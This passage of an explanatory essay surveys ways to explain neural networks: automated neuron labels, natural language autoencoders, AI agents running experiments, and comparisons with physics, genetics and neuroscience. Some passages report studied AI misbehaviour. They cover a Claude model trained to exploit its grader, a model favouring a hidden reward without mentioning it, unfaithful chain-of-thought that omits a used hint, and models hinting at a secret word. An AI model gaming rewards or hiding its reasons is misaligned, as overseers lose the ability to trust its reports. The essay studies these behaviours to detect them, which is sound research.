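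An explanation can leave parts out and still support a guarantee only if someone can put a limit on the harm those parts could do. Compact proofs do this, but even the 95.3% guarantee leaves nearly 800,000 lists on which the model might be wrong. That may be acceptable for judging how often the model is right, but the guarantee can't rule out a particular dangerous answer, because the model could give that answer on one of those lists.

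## Can AI systems make use of explanations too long for people?

Explanations of networks stay short because people can produce only so much and can hold only so much in mind when they use an explanation. The 16 million features of the GPT-4 autoencoder exceed both limits. A researcher who spent five minutes studying and labeling each feature, working eight hours every day, would need more than 450 years to finish. Reading the list at eight hours a day would take more than three and a half years, and by the end the reader would have forgotten most of it. AI systems have eased the limit on producing explanations. The limit on what people can hold in mind is harder to ease, because a person doesn't understand a long explanation just because a machine has read it.

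### A label for every neuron

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. As The Decoder reported, the method has three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads passages of text, together with the neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short label.
2. GPT-4 then uses only the label to predict the neuron's activations.
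3. A program compares the predictions with the real activations and scores the label.

The score is the correlation between the neuron's real and predicted activations, which is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose a neuron's real activations on "The ship sank quickly" are 0, 8, 3 and 0, and GPT-4 predicts 0, 9, 0 and 0 from the label "boats". The correlation is 0.93, although the label doesn't account for the neuron's weaker response to "sank".

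OpenAI reported that over 1,000 labels, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8. The vast majority scored poorly, and people still wrote better labels than GPT-4. Even the high scores overstated how accurate the labels were. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) audited the 0.6% of neurons that GPT-4 rated as best explained. When a label implied that its neuron would activate, the neuron activated only 64% of the time.

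These labels also described only what activates a neuron. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that activates on full stops would get the same label whether it signals that the next word needs a capital letter or helps to count sentences.

Automatic labelling soon spread from neurons to autoencoder features, as in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). The blog Astral Codex Ten describes the disappointment that followed, when a feature researchers had taken to mean "God" might turn out to activate on any vaguely religious text, or on text unrelated to religion. By 2026, AI agents were also doing much of the work in the neuron audits and in reading sparse weights.

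### Experiments at a dollar or two each

Agents can now test explanations as well as write them. Karvonen and colleagues used agents to find the causes of odd behaviour in language models. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B misread a short program, giving the range of `randomNum(10, 2)` as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. The agent proposed that the names of the function's parameters, "max" and "min", had caused the mistake. To test this, it renamed them "a" and "b". The mistake appeared in 26 of 30 responses with the original names and in one of 30 with the new ones.

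A complete investigation costs about one to two dollars. One run produced 28,330 slightly simpler investigations for about $26,000. A researcher who spent an hour on each, eight hours every day, would need nearly ten years. Karvonen and colleagues think many of the written explanations are partly wrong, so they rely only on the measured effects of the edits, which don't depend on the agent's judgement.

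Agents can also use a model's internals. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), agents based on GPT-5 tried to work out what a model's additional training had been for. They did better when they could see how the training had changed the model's activations than when they could only talk to the model.

Attribution graphs are an obvious candidate for similar help because researchers merged and labelled their features by hand. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) presents a tool that makes analyses of a model's components easier for people to follow. The paper acknowledges that users might also need richer ways to intervene in the model, such as causal scrubbing.

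### Activations in plain English

A list of labels still leaves the reader to work out what the active parts mean together. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained models at Anthropic to describe all the activations at one layer and token in ordinary English. One copy of the model, the verbaliser $V$, receives the activations $h$ and writes a description $z$. A second, shortened copy, the reconstructor $R$, sees only the description and tries to recover the activations. Training minimises the average squared error:

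$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert_2^2, \qquad z \sim V(h)$$

This formula does not require the description to be readable. To keep it readable, the researchers first train both copies on summaries of the text the model was processing. At that point, the reconstruction captures 30 to 40% of the variation in the activations. Further training raises this to 60 to 80%.

Each description has fewer than 500 tokens, about a page. But there is one for every token, so the descriptions for a 1,000-token answer could be longer than most novels.

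In one case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, as if the model had inferred that the user was really a Russian speaker. The researchers therefore looked for faulty training data and found English translations of foreign-language prompts paired with answers still in the original language.

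Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that the descriptions made false claims about the text at a "substantial rate", which stayed roughly the same throughout training. General themes were more reliable than details. For example, one description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Claims that recurred across several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true.

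*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reduced the errors with a short final phase of training that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. Using these rewards and penalties throughout training made the descriptions vague and full of hedges.

Reading the text is enough to check a claim about the text, but not a claim about the model's internal state. If a description mentions dogs when the text is a baking recipe, *How robust are natural language autoencoders* calls it "implausible" instead of false, because nobody can rule out that the model was representing dogs.

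A description can also be good enough for reconstruction without explaining anything. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment in which the right activation was identified from its description among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Choosing one item from 1,000 takes only about ten bits, so a few words about the topic might be enough. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this objection in its title. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses the related worry that a model trained to predict the text around an activation may rewrite that text and ignore the activation.

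Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' best reply is an experiment in which they asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number but said in its instructions that even numbers earned a reward. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description of its activations and used the reconstructor to turn this edit into a change in the activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. The edit didn't name odd numbers as the answer, so it seems to have changed something the model used to choose.

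### Help for an AI reader

Long descriptions might still be useful if another AI system could read them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had agents investigate a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had secretly trained to exploit flaws in the system that graded its answers. Agents with the descriptions could find this root cause without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) used similar descriptions to compare models before and after additional training. The descriptions worked better than a method that used only the models' outputs, but not better than the best existing methods.

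Karvonen and colleagues found no such benefit when they had agents predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's natural behaviour. They measured the chance that an agent would rate a random true claim above a random false one. On Gemma-3-27B, giving the agent descriptions, autoencoder features or a model that answers questions about activations changed this chance by between −0.012 and +0.004, which is indistinguishable from zero.

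The difference probably lies in the behaviour. Secret training often leaves traces of something that appears nowhere in the prompt, so an agent can look for whatever is out of place. The cause of natural behaviour is usually in the prompt, so the agent needs to know which part mattered. The English descriptions stated such a cause outright for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mainly recommend the descriptions as a source of hypotheses. But Karvonen and colleagues gave two older Claude models a summary of the behaviour in each of four published cases, including the replies in Russian. Without seeing any activations, the models named the right cause within three guesses at least 60% of the time.

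### Six pages out of 400,000

People may not have to read everything an automated reader reads, just as most people who consult an encyclopedia want only one article. If they did have to, the second human limit would remain even with a perfect automated reader.

The 160 million words of labels for the GPT-4 autoencoder would fill 400,000 pages of 400 words. Suppose an AI system wrote a one-page summary of every 20 pages, then a summary of every 20 summaries, and so on up to a single page. This would take five layers of summaries. A person could start at the top and follow one branch down to the original labels by reading six pages, in about ten minutes. They could also ask the system a question and go straight to the relevant page.

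This would work well for someone who wants to know why a bank's network refused a loan. It would work less well for a regulator who wants to be sure that the network never uses religion, because any page the regulator hasn't read might show that it does.

Each layer of summary also loses detail. If a rare exception had a 90% chance of being kept in each summary, it would have a 59% chance of getting through five to the top page. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured a similar loss in their descriptions. Condensing the descriptions to two or three sentences made the reconstruction substantially worse, while paraphrasing them or translating them into French hardly affected it.

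Bazzani and Mossing's experiments suggest that descriptions of averaged activations favour whatever persists, so they may miss a brief but dangerous exception. The researchers averaged activations over stretches of text because describing every token of a long transcript takes too much computation. When a model had invented a fact over a whole passage, averaging made this easier to detect, until the stretch became longer than the passage. Other models had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The descriptions revealed the word mainly at the start of these models' replies, and did so less often as the stretches got longer.

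The automated reader is also a network that nobody has read. It may overlook the same things as the network it explains, or make mistakes that people can't anticipate, and a third network explaining the second would have the same problem. However, people don't have to trust the reader when they can test its answers. For example, anyone who doubts the explanation about "max" and "min" can rename the parameters and run the model again. But there is no equally simple test for the claim that the unread pages contain nothing dangerous.

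Some researchers already design explanations for machines. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) has AI agents develop statistical models that other agents can easily interpret, and uses language models to judge how interpretable the statistical models are. It acknowledges that these judgments may be a poor measure of whether people can read the statistical models.

### A proof nobody can survey

Mathematicians faced a similar problem in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to help prove the four-colour theorem. The theorem is that four colours are enough for any flat map if countries that share a border must have different colours.

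The idea of the proof is short. Suppose that some maps need five colours, and take the smallest of them. If one of its countries has only three neighbours, shrinking that country to a point gives a smaller map, which needs at most four colours. When the country is put back, its neighbours use at most three colours, which leaves one free. Four colours are then enough for the original map, so the smallest map that needs five can't contain a country with three neighbours.

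Appel and Haken listed nearly 2,000 more complicated arrangements, at least one of which would have to appear in such a map. A computer then took more than 1,000 hours to check that none of them could appear.

In 1979, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that this changed what mathematicians meant by a proof. They had always been able to *survey* a proof, that is, to read it through and check each step. Nobody could survey the computer's part, so they had to accept it much as scientists accept the result of an experiment. Other philosophers replied that mathematicians also take long handwritten proofs partly on trust.

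Later mathematicians cut the list to 633 arrangements, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version of the proof in which a program checked every logical step. This removed most of the doubt about whether the theorem is true, but it did little to explain why four colours are enough, beyond showing that none of the 633 cases is an exception.

A network might have an explanation like this, with a general idea that people can follow and a long list of cases that only a machine can check. Someone colouring a map needs only the result, and a regulator might likewise accept a guarantee without following its proof. But the list of cases doesn't help with a map on a ring-shaped surface, which can need seven colours. Similarly, a checked result about a network doesn't help by itself when conditions change.

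The explanations that AI systems give of neural networks can't yet be checked as reliably as the four-colour theorem was. The theorem is an exact statement, and the programs that checked it follow known rules. An explanation such as "The model suspects that this is a test" is inexact, and another language model often judges whether it is true.

### A model that teaches

People can also hold more in mind if they learn better concepts, as doctors do with "hypertension". *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that language models teach people such concepts. In agentic interpretability, the model talks with a person over many turns, works out what they already understand, and uses this to help them understand the model better. Kim and colleagues hope this could teach people concepts that no human has yet thought of.

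This is the only approach here that tries to raise the second limit instead of working around it. Its main weakness is that it needs a cooperative model. Kim and colleagues accept that it may sacrifice completeness and is less suitable when the stakes are high and the model might be deceptive. It is also hard to evaluate because each person's replies shape the explanation, so two people may receive quite different ones.

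Many models write out their steps before they answer, but Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that these steps aren't reliable enough to serve as a short explanation. To be faithful, the written steps must affect the answer and include every important cause. Claude 3.5 Haiku fails this test on 36 + 59. When asked how it got the answer, it describes adding the digits and carrying the one, but leaves out the approximate paths that researchers found inside it. In another experiment, researchers included the answer in the question as a hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned using the hint only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Barez and colleagues note that such tests may overstate the problem, and they still consider written reasoning useful for communication and monitoring.

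### Do people predict better?

AI systems will have eased the second limit if people who use them can predict a network's failures better than people who don't. It isn't enough for users to like an explanation or feel that they understand it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility from its faithfulness and from its usefulness for achieving a goal.

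In a small trial reported in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them. With the explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Accuracy rose six percentage points on questions that changed the context and fell two on questions written by GPT-3.5.

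That trial tested a model's short explanations of itself, so it doesn't settle whether long accounts of a network's internals would help. Karvonen and colleagues' test did involve internals, but AI agents made the predictions, and agents may be a poor substitute for people. In the trial with 28 participants, a language model that made the same yes-or-no predictions agreed with the participants only about 60% of the time. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to explain their own behaviour. These explanations helped weaker AI predictors but misled stronger ones with specific claims that were often wrong.

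A better trial could follow the design of *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), in which 125 people looked for planted errors in solutions to school mathematics problems. Researchers could plant faults in a network, then give one group an automated reader and another group only the network's answers. Both groups would have the same time, and the researchers would count how many faults each predicted.

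## How do other sciences explain systems that have no compact mechanism?

Long before anyone built a large neural network, scientists had to explain systems with too many parts to examine one by one, such as a litre of air, a human genome or a brain. In AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that interpretability researchers should learn from these other fields and start from properties of the whole system. They point out that meteorologists don't trace every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists measure what each neuron adds to a thought. But physicists, geneticists and neuroscientists use quite different kinds of explanation, and each kind works only under certain conditions.

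### Why a gas needs so few numbers

A litre of air contains about $2.5 \times 10^{22}$ molecules. Nobody could track them all, but one line describes the gas well:

$$PV = NkT$$

Here $P$ is the pressure, $V$ the volume, $N$ the number of molecules, $T$ the temperature and $k$ a constant.

This works because the differences between molecules average out. If each molecule is equally likely to be in either half of a container, the number in one half typically differs from the expected number by a fraction of about $1/\sqrt{N}$. With 100 molecules, that is 10%. With a litre of air, it is about six parts in a trillion, far too little to notice.

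*More Is Different* (Anderson, 1972) accepts that the same fundamental laws control all matter, but denies that this lets scientists work upwards from those laws to everything else. At each level of size and complexity, "entirely new laws, concepts, and generalizations are necessary". One of Anderson's reasons was broken symmetry, in which a large collection of simple objects loses a symmetry that the forces between them have. For example, the forces between atoms favour no particular direction, but the atoms in a crystal line up in rows that point in particular directions. To describe the crystal, a physicist needs the idea of an axis, which doesn't apply to a single atom.

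This is a good reason to look for terms larger than a single weight, but it doesn't guarantee that a few of them will be enough. Lillicrap and Kording explain why the comparison with a gas fails for brains. The atoms of a gas are interchangeable, and past events soon stop affecting them. But each brain cell may be unique, and events as far back as the animal's birth may still affect it.

Unlike the molecules of a gas, the features of a trained network are not interchangeable. If two molecules swap velocities, the pressure stays the same, but when researchers replaced Claude 3.5 Haiku's "Texas" features with its "California" ones, the answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento". The closest thing networks have to a gas law is a formula that predicts a model's average loss from its size. Such formulas can be accurate, but they don't show which answers a model will get wrong.

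### A hundred thousand influences on height

Geneticists once expected a handful of genes to account for most of the inherited variation in a trait. A 1999 study of autistic siblings suggested that 15 or more places in the genome might contribute to autism, which seemed strikingly high at the time. Boyle, Li and Pritchard (2017), in *An expanded view of complex traits*, estimated that more than 100,000 variants (single letters of DNA that differ between people) affect height. The 697 places with the clearest effects account for only 16% of the variation in height. The median variant is associated with a height difference of 0.14 millimetres.

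Boyle and colleagues proposed an "omnigenic" model to explain this. In this model, a modest number of core genes act directly on a trait, but genes regulate one another in such a dense network that nearly any gene active in the relevant tissue slightly affects the core genes. These peripheral genes may outnumber core genes by 100 to 1 or more.

Many weak effects can add up to more than a few strong ones. A gene's contribution to the variation in a trait grows with the square of its effect. Suppose there are 100 peripheral genes for every core gene, each with a fifth of the core gene's effect. One peripheral gene contributes a twenty-fifth as much variation as the core gene, but all 100 together contribute four times as much.

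Geneticists can still predict a trait without explaining each variant. They use a polygenic score:

$$\text{score} = \sum_j \beta_j x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the number of copies of variant $j$ that a person carries (0, 1 or 2), and $\beta_j$ is its estimated effect. *A practical view of fine-mapping and gene prioritization* presents such scores as an alternative when effects are so small that it's unclear what a single variant's causal role means. The score has the same form as the apnea scorecard but can have many thousands of lines.

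Some of the mechanism does have a shorter description. In *Causal modeling of gene effects from regulators to programs to traits*, Ota, Spence and colleagues (2025) studied the amount of haemoglobin in red blood cells. They combined data on people who carry a broken copy of a gene with an experiment that had turned down each active gene, one at a time, in a line of leukaemia cells. Of the ten genes with the largest effects on the trait, seven also appeared to affect a gene for haemoglobin, all in the predicted direction. They then grouped genes whose activity rises and falls together into 60 "programs", and used these to trace how thousands of genes influence three blood traits. They thought a complete map of which gene affects which would be extremely difficult, if not infeasible, to make with current data.

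Wray (2018) agrees that there are many small regulatory effects but questions whether it is useful to assume that a few "core" genes play key roles. Boyle and colleagues themselves allow that the difference between core and peripheral genes may be one of degree, and that some diseases may have no core genes.

### A worm and a video game

The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists published a nearly complete map of their connections in 1986. Forty years later, nobody can fully explain the worm's behaviour from this map, partly because it doesn't show how each neuron responds to its input.

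Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested whether neuroscientists' methods would work if this information were complete. They applied the methods to a chip that engineers already understand, the MOS 6502, a version of which ran an early Atari games console. A simulation let them record and alter all 3,510 of the transistors they studied while the chip started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They tried several methods:

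- **Wiring.** An algorithm sorted some of the transistors into types by their connections. Physically, the chip has only one type.
- **Damage.** Disabling a transistor had no effect in 1,565 cases and stopped all three games in 1,560. In 186 cases it stopped only one game, but it would be wrong to call any of these a "Donkey Kong transistor", because they do simple jobs such as adding digits.
- **Activity.** Some transistors seemed to respond to the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. None of the five that the researchers show was directly related to it.
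- **Summary.** The researchers reduced all the activity to six signals. Some matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing, but this gave little insight into how the chip processes information.

Yet electrical engineering students learn a fairly compact explanation of how the chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out with parts such as adders and registers (small stores for numbers), and moves on to the next. So the failure of these methods to find a compact mechanism is weak evidence that none exists.

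The experiment is also a warning for neural network researchers, whose ablations resemble the damage test. Jonas and Kording think the damage test would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Network researchers can do something similar by choosing prompts for one narrow task, such as closing a quotation mark. This makes their results easier to interpret, but a part that matters for quotation marks may still have a much more general function.

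Some systems with many parts can still be described with a few numbers. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) describes an artificial network of 5,000 neurons whose connections confine its activity to six dimensions, so six numbers are enough to specify its state at any moment. The researchers could recover these dimensions from recordings of the network's spontaneous activity.

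### Rooms and cubicles

Engineers designed the chip in modules, which they can study separately. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, described near decomposability, a weaker condition that also allows parts to be studied separately. *Complex systems* (2011) explains that the parts of a nearly decomposable system affect one another, but that these effects are small compared with the overall workings of the system.

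Psych Safety's summary of Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* describes his example of heat in an insulated building. Heat flows quickly between the cubicles in a room and slowly between rooms. Suppose all the cubicles are the same size, and one room has two at 16 and 24 degrees while the other has two at 10 and 14. Each room soon settles at its own average, 20 degrees in the first and 12 in the second, and the whole building later settles at 16. We can ignore the second room when predicting temperatures in the first over the next few minutes, but to predict them over the next day we need the second room's average, though not the temperature of each of its cubicles.

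Some circuits in trained networks meet this condition better than others. In OpenAI's weight-sparse model, the core of the quotation-mark circuit had only a few dozen connections to the rest of the network, but the bracket circuit had hundreds. Circuits in ordinary networks, which have far more connections, are probably harder to separate.

Weak connections can also matter more in a network than in a building. *Simon on complexity* (2013) points out that when causes combine nonlinearly, a small difference can have a large effect, which makes it harder to separate one subsystem's influence from another's. Suppose a neuron activates only if its input exceeds 1, and its own circuit supplies 0.99. An extra 0.02 from an unrelated part of the network will switch it on, but a researcher who studies only the circuit would predict that it stays off.

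### When the only way to predict is to run it

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and computer scientist, is more pessimistic and claims that trained networks are computationally irreducible. A process is irreducible if the only way to find out what it will do is to carry out every step. Astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be in a thousand years without working through each day in between. Nobody knows a similar shortcut for rule 30, the simple rule for rows of cells that networks failed to learn in Finzi and colleagues' experiments. Wolfram thinks that training puts together whatever pieces of computation happen to work, so people shouldn't expect to find a simple explanation of the resulting network.

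Much of a large network may have no compact mechanism, but nobody has proved this, and some networks do have one. For example, a small network that learned clock arithmetic uses a method that can be described in a few lines.

An irreducible system can still have a compact mechanism. Rule 30, like the formula for perfect chess, can be stated very briefly, but someone has to carry it out to learn the outcome.

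The lack of a shortcut hardly matters for a single answer, because anyone with access to a language model can run it and see what it does. It matters for guarantees about inputs nobody has tried. If the network were irreducible in every respect, the only way to check such a guarantee might be to run the network on every possible input. But a process can be irreducible in detail and still have predictable averages, as a gas does.

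### Starting from the top

Representation engineering, the method that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend, looks for such large-scale regularities in a network's activations. In a simple version, researchers run a model on prompts that tell it to be honest and on matching prompts that tell it to be dishonest. They then subtract the average activations at one layer:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{honest}} - \bar{h}_{\text{dishonest}}$$

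They can monitor the model by measuring how far its activations point along $v$. They can also try to make it more honest by adding a multiple of $v$ to the activations $h$ while it runs:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change.

According to AI Frontiers, researchers have used representation engineering to make models more honest, protect them against prompts designed to make them misbehave, edit their values and remove knowledge that could be used for harm. But Hendrycks helped develop the method, and the article gives no figures for these results.

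Most of these achievements are also forms of control, and people can control a system without being able to explain much about it. Someone can warm a room by turning a dial without knowing how the boiler works. Likewise, if adding $v$ makes a model's answers more honest, this shows $v$ affects honesty, but not how the model separates true statements from false ones. The comparison with temperature also overstates how much $v$ explains. Physicists know why temperature is enough to predict a gas's pressure at a given density, whereas $v$ is an average over whichever prompts the researchers chose. It may mean something different on other text, as BERT's neuron 221 did.

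Models often behave much as before when researchers remove entire layers. Hendrycks and Hiscott use this as a further argument for top-down explanation, taking it to show that individual parts offer less insight than the organisation between them. But 45% of the transistors in Jonas and Kording's chip were dispensable when removed one at a time, and engineers still explain the chip by what its parts do. A system may work without a part because another part can take over, or because the test doesn't require that part.

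Their example of the weather is also compatible with mechanistic explanation. Forecasters divide the atmosphere into cells, rather than tracing molecules, and calculate how air, heat and moisture move between them. This is a mechanistic explanation with well-chosen parts. Researchers who look for features and circuits have likewise given up on reading single weights and are trying to find parts of that kind.

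### Explaining the recipe

Lillicrap and Kording propose to explain a network by its architecture, its objective (what training rewards) and its learning rule (how training changes the weights), together with a pointer to the data. All of these except the data fit into short equations and recipes. This approach would leave most of the trained weights unexplained. They suggest that neuroscientists should also ask how the brain learns to work, instead of how it works. Simon distinguished recipes from blueprints, as Psych Safety notes, and a recipe can be much shorter than a blueprint of what it makes.

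Explanations of this kind already account for some general facts about networks. Huang and colleagues explained why small models fail on rare tasks by showing how updates for common tasks overwrite what the models learn about rare ones. Another example is grokking, in which a network seems only to memorise its training data for a long time, then abruptly begins to handle new cases. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the network's internal complexity typically falls during this change, as if the network were replacing memorised examples with something more general.

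However, knowing how a network was trained doesn't explain a particular answer. Two networks trained in the same way from different random starting points have different weights, and one may approve a loan that the other rejects. Their shared training method can't tell the applicant the reason for the rejection. Similarly, natural selection explains in general why animals have eyes, but an eye surgeon still needs to know the eye's anatomy.

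The recipe also moves much of the complexity into the data. Lillicrap and Kording concede that someone who heard the images and labels read out wouldn't understand them as a whole. A language model's training text can run to trillions of tokens, so a short recipe may depend on more text than anyone could read.

They defend their choice by arguing that trained weights are useful only for the exact task the network already performs, while the recipe helps people build new networks. This makes sense for an engineer, but a regulator who has to approve one trained network cares about that network and its task.

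### Building a curve detector by hand

In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook agree with Hendrycks and Hiscott that large networks are best studied like organisms, but they draw the opposite conclusion. Biologists have made progress by dividing a function into smaller ones, finding the parts that perform them, and testing how those parts work together. Kästner and Crook want AI researchers to do the same.

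Biologists have found compact mechanisms for some functions. Lillicrap and Kording mention the vestibulo-ocular reflex, which keeps the gaze steady when the head moves. The eyes turn at roughly the same speed as the head, in the opposite direction. Lillicrap and Kording think good models are possible here because the part of the world this reflex deals with is simple, and they don't expect the same for recognising images.

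Kästner and Crook's main example, however, comes from image recognition. Olah, Cammarata and their collaborators studied neurons in InceptionV1 that detect curves. The circuit spans five layers and has about 50,000 parameters, but a few sentences can describe how it works. Early neurons detect small stripes, later ones combine these into lines and rough curves, and the last ones combine those into curves. To rule out that the neurons merely recognised certain curved objects, the researchers tested them on artificial images with different colours and fills.

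They then set the weights of a new curve detector by hand, following their description, and it responded much as the original did. This is stronger evidence than a label or an ablation, because a description that left out something important would probably have produced a detector that behaved differently. The hand-built detector also passes, on a small scale, Lillicrap and Kording's test of building a network without training. But curves are among the simplest things an image network detects, and nobody has rebuilt a whole modern network this way.

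Knowing a mechanism can also help people predict mistakes. CLIP, the network that matches images with captions, classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which explains the mistake and suggests that other labels would cause similar ones.

Kästner and Crook give three reasons to expect more success with networks than with brains. People know everything about how a network was built and trained, they can perform any experiment on it, and they can design networks to be easier to study. The microprocessor shows that access alone isn't enough, since Jonas and Kording could also record and alter every transistor. They might have done better if they had known to look for adders. The ability to design easier networks is more distinctive, because biologists can't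 breed a mouse with only a thousandth of the usual neural connections. The weight-sparse models are an attempt to design such networks, though training them takes a lot of compute.

### Which comparison fits best

Genetics is probably the closest match for large language models. In both cases, researchers have found strong local mechanisms alongside many weak influences, and neither a short list of causes nor an average describes the whole. In Chinchilla, a small set of parts accounted for most of the direct effect on multiple-choice answers, but a full account would have to include the rest. Ota and colleagues' programs are a promising model for such an account because they group thousands of small influences by what they do, without tracing each one.

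Partial explanations can also be useful in genetics. *Challenges in understanding common disease* gives the example of statins, which lower cholesterol and reduce the risk of heart disease even though many genes influence both. Doctors didn't need to understand every gene to find a good place to intervene. This supports the pragmatic view of interpretability, at least where people can measure whether an intervention works.

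But the comparison has two weaknesses. The effects of variants on height largely add up, which is why a polygenic score can work, whereas parts of a network can switch one another on or cancel each other out. Geneticists also mostly explain why people differ, while network researchers want to know how a particular network works.

The most serious difference is in what researchers can safely ignore. A geneticist who overlooks a variant that changes height by 0.14 millimetres will hardly ever misjudge anyone's height as a result, whereas a rarely used connection in a network may completely determine the answer when it is used.
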